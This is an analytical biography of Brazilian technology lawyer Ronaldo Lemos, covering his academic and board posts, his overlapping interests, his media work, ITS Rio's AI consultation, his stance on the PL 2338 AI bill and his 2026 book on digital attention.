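| Autumn 2005 | Oxford, Centre for Brazilian Studies | Visiting researcher | Intellectual property and technology |
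| 2011–12 | Princeton, Center for Information Technology Policy | Visiting researcher | Brazilian digital policy |
| From 2013, end date unclear | MIT Media Lab | Visiting researcher and representative in Brazil | Technology and civic life |
| 2013–24 | Rio de Janeiro State University (UERJ) | Regular teaching | Computer law |
| 2017–20 | Columbia, School of International and Public Affairs | Visiting professor | Technology policy in developing countries |
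| 2020–22 | Columbia, same school | Senior adjunct researcher | Technology policy |
| From 2020, end date unclear | Tsinghua, Schwarzman College | Teaching on a master's programme | Technology policy in developing countries |

The 2015 date that some accounts give for the Oxford visit is almost certainly a misprint for 2005. The records usually cited for the visit are a list of the centre's visitors from 1997 to 2007 and a 2006 college yearbook. CopyrightX dates the visit to Michaelmas (autumn) term 2005.

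He gave a public lecture at Princeton on the Brazilian approach to intellectual property, privacy, culture and innovation. He also did research at MIT's Center for Civic Media, which studied how people use media and technology in public life. At Columbia he held a visiting chair named after the writer Edward Larocque Tinker and taught a course called "Tech Policy and Culture in the Developing World: Living on the Edge". He taught a similar course at Tsinghua in Beijing. Some biographies call him a full professor there, but there is firm evidence only for the course, and Tsinghua's Schwarzman College relies heavily on visiting teachers.

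### Boards and councils

The World Economic Forum's profile of Lemos still lists him on Mozilla's board and at his previous law firm, though he left both in 2020. Because old biographies like this stay online for years, the table marks a post as continuing only if a source updated in 2026 still lists it.

| Body | What it does | His role and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Social Communication Council | Advises Congress on the media | Member from August 2012; second term from July 2015, as vice-president; ended |
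| Access Now | Campaigns for digital rights | Board member from 2013 until at least late 2017; ended |
| Mozilla Foundation | Owns the company that makes the Firefox browser | Board member, May 2014 to February 2020 |
| Museum of Tomorrow | Science museum in Rio | Scientific council, later the board; since at least 2018; continuing |
| Stellar Development Foundation | Supports a blockchain network for payments | Adviser from 2014, board member since April 2020; continuing |
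| Oversight Board | Reviews Meta's decisions on content | Member since May 2020; continuing |
| Folha de S.Paulo | Newspaper | Editorial board since September 2021; continuing |
| Spotify Safety Advisory Council | Advises the company on harmful content | Founding member since June 2022; continuing |

Article 224 of the constitution provides for the Social Communication Council, where Lemos represented civil society alongside members from media companies and the media professions. The council gives Congress non-binding opinions on matters such as broadcasting and press freedom. Spotify's council is also advisory. Its members discuss policy on hate speech, disinformation and extremism, but the company decides what to do about individual songs or podcasts.

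In 2025 Lemos coordinated the High-Level Council on Technology, Innovation and Climate for COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém. The council proposed a digital public infrastructure for climate governance. This usually means shared systems that many services can build on, as banks and shops do with Pix, Brazil's instant payment network. Lemos's role is probably over, because Brazil's presidency of the climate talks ended with the next conference, in November 2026.

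He therefore seems to have no regular university post in December 2026. He works mainly at ITS Rio, at his law firm and on the boards marked as continuing in the table.

### How the Oversight Board decides a case

The Oversight Board is the most powerful of these bodies, because Meta has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to review a decision, and Meta can also refer cases. A committee of board members selects a small number of cases, usually ones that affect many people or raise difficult policy questions.

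A panel of five members, including at least one from the region concerned, then takes the case. The panel normally invites public comments, reads statements from the user and from Meta, and may consult experts. It compares Meta's decision with the company's rules and international human rights standards, and drafts a ruling. A majority of the full board must approve the draft before it becomes final. Meta must then carry out the ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. The company must reply publicly but may reject the recommendations.

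In January 2023 a Facebook user posted a video of a Brazilian general urging people to go to Congress and the supreme court, days before rioters stormed both. Other users reported it, but Meta's reviewers repeatedly left it up. Meta removed it only after the board chose the case. That June the board issued a binding ruling that overturned Meta's original decision to leave the video up. It also made a non-binding recommendation that Meta find a way to assess how well it protects elections.

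Lemos can argue for a result, vote on drafts and dissent, but he cannot restore or remove a post himself. When he joined, he told a Brazilian interviewer that he would not be deciding alone. The board does not name the members of each panel, and it publishes minority opinions without names. Lemos may well have been on the panel for a Brazilian case, but outsiders cannot tell, so they cannot fairly credit or blame him for a ruling. Members can serve up to three three-year terms, so he could stay until 2029.

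### Law practice and overlapping interests

After more than a decade away, Lemos returned to legal practice in 2013 at Pereira Neto | Macedo, where he led the media and intellectual property work. In 2020 he and his team moved to Rennó Penteado Sampaio in Rio, where he is the partner responsible for the technology practice. Souza, one of his two co-founders at ITS Rio, is also a partner at the firm, according to RioMarket's *Carlos Affonso Souza*.

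Lemos's biographies openly list most of these overlapping posts, but readers cannot easily see who pays for the work. Brazilian lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, and outsiders generally cannot tell which technology companies, if any, Rennó Penteado Sampaio represents when Lemos comments on a law that would affect them.

ITS Rio has disclosed more, but its 2016 report lists sponsors and partners together and gives no amounts. The list includes Google Brazil, Facebook, the online marketplace Mercado Livre, the Ford Foundation, the World Bank and several universities. A reader cannot tell whether Facebook gave money or only took part in an event.

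The same list includes Access Now and the Mozilla Foundation, and Lemos sat on both boards at the time. He held senior positions at both ITS Rio and Access Now when they opposed Anatel's plan in 2015. This was hardly a conflict, since the two groups had similar aims, but they were less separate than they looked to the public. The overlap in cryptocurrency is more awkward. ITS Rio ran a Bitcoin project in 2015 and planned a broader one on blockchain, while Lemos was already advising Stellar, a network with its own cryptocurrency. The institute also listed Mercado Bitcoin, a Brazilian exchange, among its sponsors and partners.

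After a court suspended WhatsApp in Brazil in December 2015, ITS Rio counted fifteen news reports that used its experts. Facebook, which owned WhatsApp, was on the institute's list. The institute had long opposed broad restrictions on the internet, so its experts had their own reasons to object to the suspension. None of these examples shows that a funder or client changed anyone's opinion.

Published criticism has focused more on the institutions than on Lemos himself. In September 2020 a group of academics, journalists and campaigners formed the "Real Facebook Oversight Board" in protest, arguing that the official board was too slow and too limited to hold the company to account. Meta's money also pays the official board's members. The board replies that this money goes through an independent trust, and that Meta cannot take it back or dismiss a member over a ruling. Its charter bars conflicts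 of interest that could compromise members' judgement. These safeguards protect individual rulings, but they do not address the complaint that Meta decided how much power the board would have.

ITS Rio answers such concerns with its independence rules. The 20% limit is useful because it means the institute could survive losing any one donor. But the rules cover ITS Rio's funders, not its directors' outside clients or what directors should disclose when they speak in public. Lemos's byline in Folha has usually described him as a lawyer and a director of ITS Rio, which is accurate but leaves out Meta's Oversight Board, Stellar and Spotify.

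## What does he tell the public about technology and AI?

Lemos first wrote for Folha de S.Paulo in 2004 and has had a column there since June 2009. It started in Folhateen, the paper's supplement for teenagers, and now appears weekly. For years he closed each column with three short entries headed "Já era", "Já é" and "Já vem", roughly "gone", "here" and "coming". He also wrote a monthly column for the magazine Trip from 2006 to 2020. *Futuros Possíveis* ("Possible Futures"), his 2012 collection, has more than 300 pieces from Folha, Trip and the Overmundo website. In September 2021 he joined Folha's editorial board, which advises the paper.

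He began working in television in 2008 as a technology commentator on the GloboNews programme *Estúdio i*, where he stayed for about ten years. In 2011 he presented *Mod MTV*, filmed in New York, and from 2013 to 2015 he was one of four hosts of *Navegador*, a GloboNews discussion programme. He also helped write *Esquenta!*, a TV Globo variety show. His 2014 segment on that show was called "What we want for Brazil", and ten years later he asked almost the same question about AI.

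### Expresso Futuro

Since 2017 Lemos has written and presented *Expresso Futuro* ("Future Express"), a documentary series for the educational channel Canal Futura. He travels to places where people already use a new technology and shows viewers how it works there. TV Globo has repeated some seasons on *Fantástico*, its Sunday-night news magazine, which has a much larger audience.

In China he covered financial technology, cities and live-stream selling, in which traders show goods on camera and viewers order them while watching. In Kenya and Mozambique he looked at how traders use technology. The series has also covered inventions based on techniques handed down for generations.

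The report on Chinese cities presented local solutions, including instant payments, as ideas for the future of cities elsewhere. By then, shoppers in Chinese cities commonly paid by scanning a code with a phone, using private apps such as Alipay and WeChat Pay. Lemos brought the subject to a general audience early, and admirers credit the programme with anticipating Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in November 2020. But the central bank had been designing Pix since 2018, and it chose a different model, a public network that connects all the banks.

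In 2019 *Expresso Futuro* won a prize from Televisión América Latina, a network of the region's public and cultural broadcasters, and a Gold Panda at the Sichuan Television Festival. Some accounts compare the Gold Panda to an Emmy, which overstates its prestige. Chinese authorities help organise the festival, so the award is better evidence that the programme was well received in China than that it was accurate.

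The payments company Stone sponsored the China production, which dealt largely with the country's boom in financial technology. As a Brazilian payments firm, Stone had an interest in favourable coverage of its industry. Its interest in this lesson was less simple, because it earned much of its money from card payments and Pix would compete with them.

### The council and its consultation

Lemos founded the Council on Artificial Intelligence and Society (CIAS) in 2024. According to ITS Rio's *The Public Consultation Project on Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, the institute formed it with Abranet and brought in figures from several parts of society. The paper does not list the members, so it is hard to judge how balanced the council is.

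The council's main activity was a public consultation on what Brazilians wanted from AI. ITS Rio published the results in 2025 as *O que queremos da Inteligência Artificial?* ("What do we want from artificial intelligence?"). Lemos had asked the same question in the title of an April 2024 Folha column, which ITS Rio later cited when it argued that there was no agreement in Congress or among the public on how to regulate AI.

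More than 1,300 people registered on the website, which stayed open for six months and had seven discussion forums. Risk control drew 23% of contributions, competitiveness 17% and jobs 14%. The organisers borrowed from vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project that uses online discussion to help prepare laws. They also held workshops, three of them at Campus Party, a technology festival:

| Workshop | Main requests |
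|---|---|
| Campus Party, São Paulo | An inclusive and transparent process for writing AI rules |
| Campus Party, Recife | Tax incentives for open-source AI; AI in the school curriculum |
| Campus Party, Goiânia | AI run on renewable energy; environmental monitoring; technical training |
| Engineers and industry | Innovation hubs; closer links between universities and companies |
| Health technology | No taxes on AI equipment; links between universities and public hospitals |
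| Postgraduates at ITS Rio and UERJ | Guaranteed research funding; stronger computing infrastructure |

Several of these requests reappeared in the Goiás AI law, so the exercise clearly had some influence. It is weaker evidence of what Brazilians in general want, because people at a technology festival are unusually interested in technology. The 3,000 people ITS Rio counts at the three Campus Party events also include audiences for talks, and people can register on a website without contributing to it.

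ITS Rio found that participants mostly asked questions or offered information in a neutral tone, and had no clear idea of what to expect from AI. It blamed this partly on sensational media coverage of the risks and a lack of information about Brazil's potential. It concluded that the government should put infrastructure first, including data centres, clean energy and access to chips. This recommendation reflects the institute's views more than the participants', since ITS Rio also complained that public discussion neglected infrastructure.

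Unlike the Marco Civil consultation, the 2024 one had no official draft for people to amend, and no ministry had promised to respond. ITS Rio said it would pass the contributions to Congress and the science ministry.

### The dispute over PL 2338

PL 2338 sorts AI systems by risk and sets more obligations for those that could do more harm. ITS Rio has criticized the bill, counting 56 obligations in it against 39 in the European Union's AI Act. The institute also examined more than 100 Brazilian AI applications and judged that about 35% might count as high-risk. It worries that Brazil, with a much smaller AI industry than the richest countries, would adopt heavier rules than Europe and discourage its own developers.

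The number of obligations is a crude measure, since one audit can cost a company more than ten simple notices. The 35% figure is more useful, but it doesn't show that the bill is badly written. The applications came from fields such as health and education, where mistakes can seriously harm people, and a careful law might well classify many of them as high-risk.

Lemos spoke by video at the Senate's 2024 hearing on self-regulation. According to the Senate's record, the other speakers came from the National Confederation of Industry, an American technology trade association, a Washington policy centre and a Brazilian law school. His institute's concern about excessive duties was close to a common business objection, though sharing a panel with industry groups doesn't make him their spokesman.

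The best reply came from the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which has members from government, business, academia and civil society. In its *Nota pública sobre o atual debate em torno da regulação* (2026), the committee said that Brazil urgently needed AI rules, both to protect citizens' rights and to encourage innovation. Lemos and his colleagues had made a similar case for the Marco Civil. If clear rules help innovation, delay hurts businesses too, and the dispute is about which duties do enough good to justify the burden they impose.

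ITS Rio also complained that the bill was moving too fast and without proper participation. It contrasted the bill with the Marco Civil, whose open process it dated from 2007 to 2014, although the online consultation took up only a small part of that time. The institute had a stronger point about transparency, because it had to file a freedom-of-information request to get all the contributions the Senate had received.

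The Senate passed PL 2338 in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies then gave it to a special committee. Carneiro and Fernandes (2025), in *Informação Técnica*, summarised the committee's hearing of 16 September 2025. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) classified the speakers from the second hearing onwards and found that 33.1% came from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the scientific and technical community. Infrastructure and data centres were among the main topics, so Congress was by then discussing the subject that ITS Rio thought neglected.

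These hearings partly address the complaint about participation, but the committee chose the speakers, whereas anyone could comment on the draft of the Marco Civil. CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial* (2025) confirms that the bill was still before the Chamber in November 2025. In January 2026 the committee was still calling for rules. It is unclear whether the Chamber has voted since then.

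### National capacity, jobs and market power

Lemos has backed open-source models most clearly through the Goiás law. The consultation produced a proposal for a "Rouanet Law" for open-source AI. The Rouanet Law lets companies and individuals deduct money they give to cultural projects from their income tax, so the AI version would presumably do the same for money given to open models. Participants also proposed a free-trade zone for AI and public cloud computing that universities, civil society and Brazilian firms could use.

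ITS Rio argues that Brazil is better placed to host AI infrastructure than to compete in software, because it has plenty of clean energy and a good location for data connections. The institute also thinks hosting would give Brazil the bargaining power it needs to make its AI laws effective.

One participant in the consultation objected that Brazil lacks the hardware. Clean electricity is little use without chips, and Brazil has to import the advanced ones. A foreign company that owns a data centre in Brazil may also keep control of what runs there. Open models help with part of this. A Brazilian agency can download one, run it on its own machines and keep using it if the supplier withdraws, but it would still depend on someone else to train the next model.

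On jobs, the consultation recommended retraining and incentives to preserve work in sectors threatened by automation. One participant wanted new official activity codes so that self-employed prompt engineers and AI artists could register their businesses. These measures are modest, and retraining helps only if there are jobs to retrain for. Paying firms to keep workers may also conflict with the tax breaks the consultation proposed for companies adopting AI.

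Market power got less attention. ITS Rio published a participant's proposal to limit large companies' purchases of AI start-ups, but its own main recommendations on competitiveness were about research funding, tax incentives and a free-trade zone. Public clouds could give smaller firms an alternative to the large suppliers, but they would not stop a dominant company from buying a promising rival.

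### AI risks

Most participants in the consultation saw AI risk in terms of familiar legal problems such as privacy, copyright, fraud and deepfakes. The proposed remedies included audits, a voluntary ethics certificate and consent for the use of a person's image or voice. None of the headline recommendations dealt with loss of control, the possibility that advanced AI systems could act against human wishes and resist correction.

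ITS Rio has proposed an AI safety institute for Brazil that would do more than test dangerous models. In *Announcing the AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*, Bottino invited foreign partners to help move AI governance "beyond risk-centric frameworks" towards inclusion, innovation and local context. CEBRI, a Brazilian international relations think tank, also published a paper on how such an institute might work.

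Adding opportunities to the agency's remit makes sense for a country that fears missing the benefits of AI, but an agency with both tasks may find it harder to announce that a popular product is unsafe. The proposal is the institute's and should not be taken as Lemos's personal view of catastrophic risk, since he has not been prominent in that debate.

His own tone has become more anxious. Palmeira (2026), in *Precisamos olhar para as pessoas ao invés dos celulares*, reported a talk that Lemos gave on 4 August 2026, the opening day of Rio Innovation Week. Lemos said he was "very worried" about AI, partly because it was arriving at a difficult moment rather than one when people were happy, rested and looking for something new. This concern is about whether people can cope with AI rather than whether they will lose control of it.

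### The monk, the yogi and the fakir

The talk was about his new book, *O Monge, o Iogue e o Faquir: Corpo, Coração e Mente no Tempo das Máquinas* ("The Monk, the Yogi and the Fakir: Body, Heart and Mind in the Time of Machines"). *Ronaldo Lemos lança livro sobre equilíbrio na era digital* (Abdo, 2026) described the book as a set of ways to regain control of one's attention and mind in front of screens.

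Lemos said that in the early days of the internet, people chose which links to click. Now a platform's algorithm selects material that will keep them watching as long as possible, because the platform sells their attention to advertisers. He thinks attention is a person's most precious possession, and that this system captures more than the mind. People grow numb while they scroll, then put the phone down, feel terrible and wonder where their time went.

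In the title, the monk therefore represents the emotions, the fakir the body and the yogi the mind. The mystic G. I. Gurdjieff taught in the early twentieth century that fakirs, monks and yogis each trained one of these faculties, and he offered a "fourth way" that worked on all three in ordinary life. Lemos uses the figures to argue that technology affects more than behaviour, and that people need to recover all three parts of themselves to make their own decisions again. The practical aim is for them to spend more time with the people they love.

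He supported this with a survey that put Brazilians' average phone use at nine hours a day, and joked that such dedication would surprise even monks. The number is probably too high for phones alone, since it is close to common estimates of the time Brazilians spend online on all devices. It would also include work, banking and messages to friends and relatives, so the complaint about wasted time fits compulsive scrolling much better than the whole nine hours.

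Lemos said the book was not a manifesto against technology. He also said that individual effort was not enough and that laws must limit new technologies. Without that second point, a book about self-discipline could seem to blame users for products that companies design to be hard to put down. His view also puts him in an unusual position because he sits on Meta's Oversight Board, which has no power to redesign the feed.

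### How his view has changed

In 2005 Lemos distrusted the record companies and film studios, and saw the mobile phone as a way for Brazilian artists to reach the public without them. By 2026 he was saying the phone could make its owner a prisoner. His distrust had shifted from the old media industry to the platforms that largely replaced it.

Lemos was already worried about attention in July 2017, when Folha published his essay *Sereias digitais, vício em tecnologia e dicas para um uso saudável* ("Digital sirens, technology addiction and tips for healthy use"). He accepted that people should limit their use of devices, but he dismissed guides to temporary disconnection as puerile and thought that ways of monetising attention would work better. A price on attention might let users share the money that platforms earn from it, though it could equally reward them for scrolling longer. Nine years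 later he put much more weight on personal practice and legal limits.

His argument about Brazil has changed less. He used to urge the country to produce more of its own digital culture, and his institute now wants it to build computing capacity and support open models. He has also long believed that Brazil needs good technology law. The Marco Civil mainly protected users, whereas the limits he called for in August 2026 would restrain companies. He could want strict rules for feeds that exploit attention and lighter ones for a small Brazilian AI developer without contradicting himself, but a general call for limits does not settle where PL 2338 should draw that line.
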